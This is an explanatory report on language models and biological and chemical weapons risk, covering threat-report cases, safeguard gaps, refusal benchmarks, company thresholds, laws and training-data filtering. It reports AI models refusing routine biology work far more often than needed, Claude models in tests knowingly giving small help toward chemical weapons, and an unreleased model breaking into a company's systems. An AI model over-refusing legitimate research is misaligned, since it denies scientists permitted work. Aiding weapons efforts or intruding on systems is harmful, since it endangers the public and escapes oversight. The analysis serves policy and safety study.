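Anthropic gives only rough estimates of how much the models helped. It judged that the models used in the longest virus project gave mainly clerical help, because they could not do expert-level biology. The grant application is a more striking example, since Claude produced the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan in about an hour. Nobody has reported how long the scientist would have taken without Claude, or whether the application was any good.

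The toxin cases also exposed a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The classifier wasn't designed to stop researchers working on new compounds with possible medical uses, so it let most of their work through.

The cases are not evidence that experts are more dangerous than novices, because Anthropic chose them partly for being hard to judge. A novice who openly asked for a weapon would make a less interesting case study. The company regards an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated.

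### Trained knowledge or general skill

Filtering the corpus might have prevented some of the help if it came from what Claude had learned about virology in training, but would have made less difference if Claude was mostly applying general skill to papers and data that the scientists supplied. For instance, EleutherAI's filtered models could answer questions about a biology abstract when it was in the prompt.

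The cases seem to involve both knowledge learned in training and general skill. Anthropic reports that the scientist in the longest virus project used Claude's knowledge of the scientific literature, at least some of which it presumably learned in training. Anthropic argued in 2025 that language models can know more subfields than any one specialist, so this knowledge could help even an expert. Editing, data analysis and programming depend more on general skill. The grant application could have drawn on either, depending on how much information the customer provided.

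Another part of the threat report, on distillation (training one model on another's output), suggests that general ability matters a lot. Anthropic's own research found that training on a leading model's output can help a model gain dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, even if that output contains little about biology. But the model would normally have learned some biology already, so better reasoning may simply have made that knowledge more useful.

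The public record is not enough to settle the question, because Anthropic has not published the conversations. Giving the same requests and documents to a model without virology knowledge would help answer it, but the GRAM models were far too small to do the work described in the report.

### Ordinary research that safeguards block

Tighter safeguards also hinder scientists whose work is harmless. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 tasks that specialists had constructed to represent threats. Depending on the agent, between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks were refused, and between 1% and 62% of the threat tasks. Nearly every agent refused routine tasks more often than threat tasks, and agents that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more threat tasks. This suggests that the agents were responding more to the subject of a request than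 to its danger.

Refusal rates also depend on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) gave 19 leading models identical prompts about biological research and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Models reached through Anthropic's service were much more likely to refuse than others. Almost all of their refusals cited the same safety policy, which the researchers interpret as a sign of standard templates rather than a judgement about each request. Counting refusals can also miss partial help, since half of the 18 models in one comparison hedged on dual-use questions but still gave some assistance.

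Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more ordinary biology questions. However, the team had already sorted the test questions by danger, and a real research project can be much harder to classify.

In August 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which switched users to a less capable model when triggered, had been producing too many false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Many of the examples were everyday questions about health or education, so the change may have helped patients and students more than virologists. That month, a researcher asked in a forum post, *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, whether models could find a way to recognise good intentions.

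Anthropic says in the threat report that a classifier cannot reliably judge a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. The company wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, and Weber also favours restricting access to trusted researchers. Such checks would reduce the need to guess intent from a prompt, but they would also exclude some legitimate scientists, particularly in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

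### A test finding about chemical weapons

The best-known recent report about chemical weapons is based on tests and involves no known attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 included results from before the model's release. In new tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, both Opus 4.6 and the earlier Opus 4.5 were more susceptible to harmful misuse. This included "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development", according to a passage quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

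The "cases" in NDTV's headline came from a safety test, in which researchers set up situations to see how a model responds so that they can correct faults before an attacker exploits them. The word could give the impression that someone had used Claude to make a chemical weapon. The finding is evidence that the models sometimes failed to refuse, but an uplift trial would be needed to show whether their help would have brought anyone closer to a working weapon.

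According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the finding was also a small part of an assessment that mainly concerned harmful actions models might take largely on their own, without malicious instructions from people. Anthropic considered the risk of such actions low but not negligible.

### How many confirmed cases there are

Anthropic's two reports contain no confirmed case of a person using a language model to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The biological cases involve real people whose purpose is unknown. The chemical finding did not involve a real attacker, although the purpose is known.

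Other developers have published little comparable evidence. Anthropic wrote in September that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of its platform's potential misuse for biological weapons. Other companies may have seen such evidence and kept it private. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but pointed out that its efforts were voluntary.

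A low public count is therefore weak evidence either that misuse is rare or that it is already happening on a large scale. Anthropic does not claim that large-scale misuse is happening, and it writes that its cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude.

Court proceedings could provide some of the evidence that monitoring lacks, because police can search a laboratory and prosecutors have to present evidence of intent. Anthropic says it shared findings about the military institute case with government authorities, but it does not mention a prosecution in any of the five cases.

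## What company frameworks and laws say about these weapons

Companies and governments wrote rules against this kind of misuse before anyone had publicly reported a case. In July 2023 seven American AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would test their models for several dangers. The first danger listed was that a model could "lower barriers to entry" for people developing or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Close variants of that phrase have since appeared in a US executive order, European law and OpenAI's policies.

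### The first company policies

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic used a model's ability to give instructions for building bioweapons as its example of an early dangerous capability. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, which it says was well before models reached today's level of biological and chemical capability.

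By July 2025 many developers had such frameworks, and METR was collecting them. Anthropic checked the collection and found that every one referred to biological risk. It called this striking because language models are general-purpose and developers could have put other threats first.

The finding is good evidence of a convention but weaker evidence that each company reached the same conclusion independently, because the companies read and borrow from one another's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, credits METR's proposal for responsible scaling policies as an influence. In Anthropic's count, a passing reference also carries the same weight as a detailed threshold.

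Two of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons, and none is specifically about cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that the company still leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats.

### The thresholds compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one threshold for help with known weapons and a higher threshold for help with new weapons. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a single critical level for CBRN weapons.

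| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replacing the rare specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Meaningful help for novices to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat with no human involvement |
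| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

The "novices" in these policies already have some technical knowledge. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example. The participants in the Active Site trial, most of them undergraduates, were close to this level.

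OpenAI's lower threshold seems easier to reach than Anthropic's because it covers help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's also requires the potential for catastrophe and help with using the weapon. But neither threshold quantifies how much help counts as "significant" or "meaningful", so a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's mainly because their staff interpret the words differently.

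Uplift also depends on what a company compares the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing some task with those tools, 10% with last year's best model and 11% with a new one. The new model more than doubles the chance of success compared with the 2021 tools, but adds only one percentage point compared with last year's model. A fixed baseline therefore keeps the threshold from rising as people get used to better models. For new weapons, Anthropic similarly uses a baseline of a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

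OpenAI's threshold for known weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same wording as the "High" threshold in its 2025 policy, which AI Lab Watch quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has revised its upper threshold more than once. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current version concerns models that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The model would have to do this for a team with, for instance, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, working on a weapon that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

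Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only models replacing scarce experts, not the other ways a model could help. The objection has some merit, because a model might speed up dozens of ordinary steps in a project without replacing anybody. Much of the help described in Anthropic's own threat report was of this kind.

The policies have also narrowed in practice from four kinds of weapon to two. Anthropic's 2025 threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI keeps the wider label but builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It explains that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

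### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic first acted on its threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 protections. These included classifiers that block a narrow range of requests and replies about CBRN weapons, and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic described the decision as precautionary. The model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

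OpenAI had warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its coming models would reach its High level. On 17 July 2025 it applied that level to ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards anyway. Google DeepMind warned in a model card, quoted by EleutherAI, that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its own critical level within months.

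Neither activation meant that a company had found its model to be over the threshold. Like WMDP, the companies' tests are better at ruling out a capability than at establishing it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that a high score does not prove a model has reached a threshold, and that it has treated models as having reached one when it could not rule this out.

This is a sensible way to handle a severe risk that is hard to measure, but it makes the ratings less informative. A "High" rating can mean either that a company has strong evidence of danger or that its tests can no longer show safety. Once a model does well on all the written tests, its successors almost certainly will too, and they will get the same rating whether they are slightly or vastly more capable.

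Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that level 3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as an employee trying to steal the model's weights. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a widely shared way to bypass the safeguards than from theft.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a larger gap, which came to light in August 2026. It reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its biological classifiers, to April 2026, the classifiers did not screen the traffic of contractors who gave feedback on the company's models. The 133 million figure counts unscreened exchanges and is not evidence that any contractor asked about weapons. The failure shows that a company can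 announce a safeguard and then fail for 11 months to apply it to a large group of users. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its risk report, which it had begun publishing only that year.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

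Known chemical and biological weapons are among the areas where Anthropic still makes a firm commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to at least level 3 protections for models that reach the thresholds for these weapons, regardless of what its competitors do. For new weapons, it commits to less than it recommends to other developers. Anthropic thinks developers whose models reach that threshold should be able to argue that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the weights. Anthropic itself plans to extend existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting such threats. It still listed this version of the policy as current on 2 December 2026.

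It has become harder to rule out that a model has reached the upper threshold, the one for new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons and judged that it had not reached the upper one, though less clearly than for earlier models. It came to the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case that this model was below the upper threshold rested on exercises in which people worked with the model and it failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated advice. Such exercises, like other planning trials, are usually small.

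Biology was the first category to reach High at OpenAI, but cybersecurity was the first to reach Critical, the next level up. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* in September 2026 that Astra had become its first Critical model. The GPT-6.2 models released in November are also Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), but remain High for biology and chemistry, the same rating ChatGPT agent received 16 months earlier.

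OpenAI is also rewriting its policy, the Preparedness Framework. It began in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to monitoring, alignment and the security of the company's research computers, none of them specific to biology. Biological and chemical weapons are still a standard part of company policies, but the incidents that forced companies to slow down in 2026 involved hacking.

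### The same wording in law and policy

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 brought the companies' language into American policy. It defined a class of powerful "dual-use" models partly by whether they could make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition covered the model's underlying capability as well as the answers users received.

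The executive order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also commissioned a study of the risks of training AI on pathogen data that the government owned or funded, but it did not require anyone to remove such data from a corpus. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

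The preamble to the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions CBRN risks in wording that closely follows the companies' 2023 promises. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives detailed guidance on these risks. Signatories that develop the most powerful models must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers who do not sign, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

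California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. The first is a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

SB 53 excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form outside AI models, which follows the logic of uplift. It is less clear how the exclusion would apply to the aggregation problem. If a model picked out twenty scattered public facts and put them in order, the finished answer might not already be public, even though each fact in it is.

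New York's RAISE Act also lists CBRN weapons among the ways a model could cause the harms the law covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Trump administration dropped Biden's order, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommends that the government test leading models for national-security risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also calls for stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These are instructions and recommendations for federal agencies, and the plan itself does not require developers to change their models. The plan leans towards expanding training data rather than restricting it. It proposes large new scientific datasets, including a possible programme to sequence the genomes of organisms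 on federal land, partly so that developers can train better biological models.

The laws have in turn shaped the companies' documents. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it complies with the California act and the European code. The framework describes CBRN risk almost word for word as the code does, and takes its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from the California act. A phrase that companies agreed on with the White House in 2023 has thus been written into legislation and then back into a company policy. These texts do agree, but much of the agreement comes from copying, so they should not be counted as a dozen separate assessments of the danger.

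### Filtering in the rules and in developers' disclosures

None of these five measures requires developers to filter weapons-related material out of training data. The European code comes closest. It lists filtering and cleaning training data first among its examples of safety measures, but developers can choose other measures that suit the risk.

The company policies contain even less about filtering training data. Anthropic's summary of its level 3 protections covers classifiers, checks on trusted users, attempts to break the safeguards, bug bounties, threat intelligence, and security, but not what the model learns. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions protecting training data from theft, but not changing the data to reduce risk.

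This follows from how the companies wrote the thresholds, which concern what a user could do with a model. A company that keeps its weights private can comply with them by controlling access and output. Developers of open-weight models cannot, so the standard protections work poorly for them.

EleutherAI points out that filtering could still be useful to companies with closed models. Developers increasingly have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If determined efforts failed to restore a dangerous ability, that would be strong evidence that the model had lacked it. A company could then argue that its model was below a threshold, instead of assuming that it was above one and relying on classifiers. No leading developer has published such an argument for biological weapons based on filtered data.

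Some developers say they filter weapons information out of their training data. OpenAI reported in its 2024 system card for GPT-4o that the material it removed before training included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information, and it later reused those filters for its open-weight gpt-oss models. But when EleutherAI reviewed developers' accounts of filtering in 2025, it found none that gave precise details of what the developers had removed or how well the filtering had worked.

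Transparency laws do not clearly require developers to disclose how they handle weapons information in training data. The European template for training-data summaries has a heading for the removal of illegal content, but virology papers are legal, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning whether it removed them. California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether they cleaned or modified their training data and why, but a sentence about quality and safety could satisfy that requirement.

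Developers have a good reason to withhold the documents they remove, as EleutherAI did. That reason does not apply to the share of the corpus removed, the filter's error rates on a sample checked by experts, or a model's test scores with and without filtering. EleutherAI published all three for its own models.

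## Arguments for and against using these weapons as the standard example

Companies and lawmakers put biological and chemical weapons at or near the top of their lists of the many ways people could misuse a language model. In 2025 Anthropic said it was concentrating on biology because a biological attack could do exceptional harm and some of the material barriers to one have fallen. The research on tests and filters suggests two more reasons: almost everyone agrees that using biological or chemical weapons is wrong, and making them takes specialised knowledge that researchers can test for and try to remove. All four reasons have some force, but they don't apply equally to both kinds of weapon, and none shows how much a language model would add to the danger.

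### The scale of the harm

A contagious disease can spread from the people first attacked to people on other continents. Anthropic regards this as a difference in kind from weapons with local effects. It also accepts that a catastrophe involving AI and biology is unlikely. One way to compare an unlikely disaster with a smaller, more frequent one is to multiply its probability by its size:

expected deaths per year = probability of an attack in a year × deaths if it happens

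Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is one chance in 10,000 of an attack that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify expensive precautions. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 10 deaths a year. Nobody has the data to choose confidently between such guesses, and Anthropic reports that its staff debate both the size of the risk and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

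The possible scale of an attack is a good reason to study the risk. But how much ordinary biology a developer should remove from a corpus also depends on how likely an attack is and how much the removal would reduce that chance.

### Cheaper materials and equipment

Anthropic argues that the materials used to be hard to get, which protected people even though no one had planned it. Synthetic DNA has since become cheaper, and standard kits and laboratory equipment are easier to buy. If a lack of materials stops fewer people, a lack of knowledge accounts for a larger share of those still stopped, and a model that supplies that knowledge matters more.

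There is disagreement over how far the barriers have fallen. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe the remaining obstacles as formidable in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, citing estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Their group included researchers from universities, policy institutes and two AI developers, Cohere and Mistral.

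Cheaper materials are also a reason to rebuild the physical barriers, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Such barriers would work against an attacker who learned everything from textbooks, whereas a filter on a language model would not.

### Agreement about right and wrong

International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so a company that refuses to help with them offends almost nobody. Other kinds of harmful text are more contentious. Sarah Ball of LMU Munich and Phil Hackemann point out in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) that societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins.

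The agreement covers the use of the weapons, but a filter acts on the science behind them. None of the members of the American board that reviewed the H5N1 bird flu papers favoured biological weapons, but they split 12 to 6 over whether to support publishing one of the papers. Developers who filter a corpus face the same kind of disagreement over many thousands of documents.

### Knowledge that researchers can test and filter

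Many virology questions have right answers, so researchers can test a model's knowledge with an exam. They can also identify much of the relevant text by its vocabulary. Manipulation and fraud are harder to study in these ways because the same words can be honest or dishonest, depending on who uses them and why.

It is reasonable to choose a research example because it is convenient, even if it isn't the most important case. Biologists learned a great deal about genetics by studying fruit flies, which they chose because flies breed quickly. EleutherAI similarly describes biology as a motivating example for its filtering method and thinks the method could work in other fields.

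The number of biology tests is a poor measure of the danger, because researchers write tests where it is easy to do so. Companies then report the results, and policies refer to what companies can measure. A serious risk with no good test could get much less attention.

### Biological and chemical weapons compared

A chemical weapon does not reproduce itself, so the amount released limits the harm, whereas a contagious disease can spread beyond the people first infected. If each case leads to two more, one infection produces 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If each case leads to fewer than one more on average, the outbreak dies out.

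That argument applies only to diseases that spread between people, and some biological weapons don't use one. According to Transformer's article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and are still the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of weapon comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that tried to make both. In 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. The cult's biological weapons programme, which Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls the most extensive yet discovered outside a government, failed repeatedly.

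A team led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig studied the cult and concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Danzig explained that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, Global Security Newswire, 2011).

The cult's history can support either side of the argument about AI. The cult had its own biological specialist and still failed, which suggests that knowledge on paper was not enough. But Bleek also found that repeated failure did not deter the cult, and a persistent group might benefit most from a patient adviser. One group's experience in the 1990s can't show which effect would be larger today.

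Discussing biological and chemical weapons together can lead people to wrongly combine the scale of a biological threat with the track record of chemical attacks. The argument from scale comes mainly from contagious disease, while the deadliest terrorist attack in these examples was chemical.

Chemical weapons raise their own concerns. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the treaty that bans them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), its scientific advisers reported that tools that speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic substances. The advisers want the OPCW to watch automated laboratories in particular, because these could make practical skill less important. They also suggested that safeguards similar to those proposed mainly for biological tools might suit chemistry.

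### A much-cited warning from drug discovery

The best-known warning about AI and chemical weapons involved a drug-discovery model, not a language model. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that the model had generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. The team made none of the molecules. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), they had been preparing a talk on misuse for an arms-control conference, and meant the paper as a "wake-up call" to people who use AI to look for medicines.

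The OPCW's advisers call the study widely cited, and journalists still use it to introduce stories about other subjects. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese edition of an article on AI and biological weapons, has the study's number of toxic molecules in its headline. The article's summary adds that quite a few scientists think existing measures are sufficient.

The study is a fair warning to drug designers, but it provides no evidence about living pathogens or about whether a chatbot could teach a novice to make a chemical weapon. Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the study, also co-wrote a 2022 article that Peppin and colleagues quote on how often people overlook tacit knowledge. A person can therefore hold both the worry and the sceptics' main reservation.

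### What the early studies could show

In April 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used the debate to warn against regulating too early. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* recalls that in 2023 experts warned of "horrifyingly easy" bioterrorism and some wanted to ban open-source language models. The trials by RAND and OpenAI then found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. ITIF concluded that experts had changed their minds and that a ban would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer.

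In December 2024, Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research and found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One, in which students with no scientific training used chatbots, reported alarming results but had no comparison group that used only the internet. The other three had such a group, and the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in all three. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish the number of participants or full details of the method.

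The review was right that this was thin evidence for a major public concern, but its conclusion that current models did not meaningfully increase the risk went somewhat further than the studies allowed. A small trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a moderate one. A caption in the paper also describes the increase as non-significant in every study with an internet comparison, although the entry for Anthropic's study says its significance is unclear. ITIF went even further beyond the evidence when it took the same results as proof that experts had settled the question.

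The claim that language models give no help with planning no longer holds for newer models. In Anthropic's trial with Claude 4 models and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, people with models wrote substantially better plans or protocols than people with only the internet. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that by April 2025, four months after the sceptical review, OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching its high-risk level, and calls this a reversal. But OpenAI's earlier result concerned a weaker model, so the company may have been right the first time.

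ITIF's point about bans has held up better. No known biological attack has come from the open models of 2023, and the laws that California and New York have since passed rely mainly on published policies and reporting. But ITIF made much the same mistake as the alarmists it criticised by treating models that were about to become obsolete as a guide to the next generation.

Peppin and colleagues avoided that mistake. They doubted that AI posed a biological danger yet, but they called it a future risk, wrote that dismissing it would be irresponsible, and asked for repeated assessments of new models. One of them, Stephen Casper, later co-led EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* study.

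### Information that is already public

Many sceptics say that a model can add little to what anyone could find online. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that even non-experts could cause biological harm without AI, because the basic information and resources are already accessible. In January 2024, an American commission on biotechnology also found that language models provided no information beyond what was on the internet.

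Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies that finding the pieces is itself difficult. He sees a stark difference between getting a synthesised answer to a typed question and searching for the parts yourself, probably without success. This is a practical example of what Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The later trials mostly support Götting. Novices using models did much better than novices using search on several computer-based biology tests, even though few of the answers could have been secret. They did no better on the long virology task, where both groups already had the main scientific paper.

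CSET's argument still applies to proposals that treat a single public fact as a dangerous secret. It is also still a good argument for physical safeguards, which work whether the attacker learned from a model, a search engine or a university course.

### From information to harm

Peppin and colleagues' most durable criticism is that researchers had studied only an early part of what an attacker would have to do. They ask for analysis of the whole chain, from intention through laboratory work to release. Information is useless to someone who can't complete the later stages.

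The point is easier to see with numbers. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of completing stage *i* after completing the ones before it, the chance of completing all *n* stages is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A hypothetical project has three stages, with a 50%, 5% and 20% chance of success, so the chance of finishing is 0.5%. If a model provides perfect information and raises the first figure to 100%, the chance of finishing only doubles, to 1%, and further help with that stage can't raise it any higher.

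The same formula also supports the case for concern, because modest help at every stage multiplies. A model that made each stage one and a half times as likely to succeed would raise the overall chance of success to about 1.7%, more than three times the original figure. A test of a single stage could then understate the danger, although a high score on an early stage can also overstate it.

In 2024 Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that linked information from a model to later stages, and two years later the request for whole-chain analysis is still largely unmet. The Active Site trial followed novices through a sequence of harmless laboratory tasks, but too few finished to show whether a model's help accumulates from one task to the next. The trial also left out getting materials and everything that happens after the laboratory. Götting told the publication Transformer that this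 later, operational side is less well understood, and most assessments of models do not cover it.

Peppin and colleagues also recommended concentrating on models built or specially trained for biology, because they thought a general model without specialist biological data was unlikely to present a risk. That advice is now less convincing, because general models outscore virologists on written troubleshooting tests, and Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects them to operate specialist biological tools for users.

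### Why attacks have been rare

After Aum Shinrikyo's attack, several American public figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years (*A review of the question of WMD terrorism*, 2019), but no such attack came. In September 2026, CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, discussed whether that "history of hype" holds lessons for current worries about AI and gene editing.

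It should at least make people wary of confident dates. But a quiet period is weak evidence against a rare disaster. If the chance of an attack in any year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of 25 years without one is:

(1 − *p*)²⁵

If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of a record with no events would be about 7%, so the record is strong evidence against a risk that high. The chance rises to 60% if the risk is 2% a year, so a risk that most governments would consider alarming would probably have produced no events.

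Biologists' behaviour is more reassuring. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and very few people with these degrees have ever attacked anyone with a pathogen. Steph Batalis of CSET told the publication Transformer that having the skill doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI could give the ability to carry out a biological or chemical attack to people who already have the motive. If one person in a million had the motive, and motive and ability were unrelated, the expected number of people with the motive among 30,000 who had the ability would be 0.03. If a model extended the ability to 30 million people, the expected number would be 30.

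The reasoning is sound, but the final step is far from established. Fewer than 10% of the novices in the Active Site trial completed even the harmless core tasks, with or without models. Most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about people with training, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. There are far fewer such people, so an increase in their ability would matter more because of the quality of their work than because of their numbers.

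Batalis also points out that there have been fewer than two dozen biological attacks in history. That is too few to tell whether a lack of knowledge has been the main barrier. If attackers have mostly lacked motive, money or organisation, filtering training data would prevent few attacks.

### Harms that work differently

Using these weapons as the standard example encourages people to apply the same remedies to other kinds of misuse. To explain why filtering has worked less well against toxic text, EleutherAI distinguishes precise knowledge, which filtering may durably suppress, from propensities, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. This distinction is a useful test of when the same remedies will work for other kinds of misuse.

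The researchers who filtered out toxic text speculated that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. EleutherAI speculates that this may be true of propensities but not of knowledge. Nobody seems to have tested this idea by filtering knowledge and behaviour from the same model with the same method.

Writing a convincing scam letter takes the same skills as writing an honest letter from a bank, and a model doesn't need rare documents to learn them. A developer could remove every known scam from the training data and still have a model that writes good ones. Political persuasion is similar, and people also disagree about when it becomes manipulation. For these harms, a developer has to rely more on monitoring how people use the model and on checks outside the model.

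Hacking is an intermediate case. Some of it depends on specialised facts, which is why the WMDP benchmark has a cybersecurity part and the GRAM experiment had a cybersecurity module. But much of it is ordinary programming used with bad intentions, and defenders need the same skills as attackers.

| Harm | Dependence on rare facts | Physical work after the model's help | Agreement on what to block |
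|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High for some steps | Extensive | Strong on weapons, weak on dual-use science |
| Hacking | Moderate | Little or none | Partial, because defenders need the skills |
| Fraud | Low | Little or none | Strong on the crime, weak on the writing |
| Toxic text | Low | None | Weak |

The need for physical work may be the most important difference between biological misuse and hacking. Someone who gets a good answer about biology still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory, which gives other people chances to intervene. A model that operates a computer can do the harm itself. The sceptics' argument that many steps separate information from harm is therefore much weaker for hacking, and governments that learned about AI risk mainly from biology could underestimate how quickly other misuse can happen.

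Researchers also have more evidence about hacking. Batalis contrasts the few biological attacks on record with the huge number of successful and failed cyberattacks. Researchers can compare predictions about hacking with what happens and correct them within months.

Some methods make sense for almost any misuse, such as comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools, or asking which stage of a task the model affects. The filter transfers less easily because it depends on the harmful knowledge being rare and distinct.

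### The cost to research and to other problems

David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on long-term risks, suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data altogether. He told Transformer that models would then be very hard to misuse and that he suspects the loss to research is worth it. The filtering experiments suggest that a broad exclusion might be more durable than a narrow one. But it would make models less useful to people who study or treat infections, who already encounter models that refuse routine questions.

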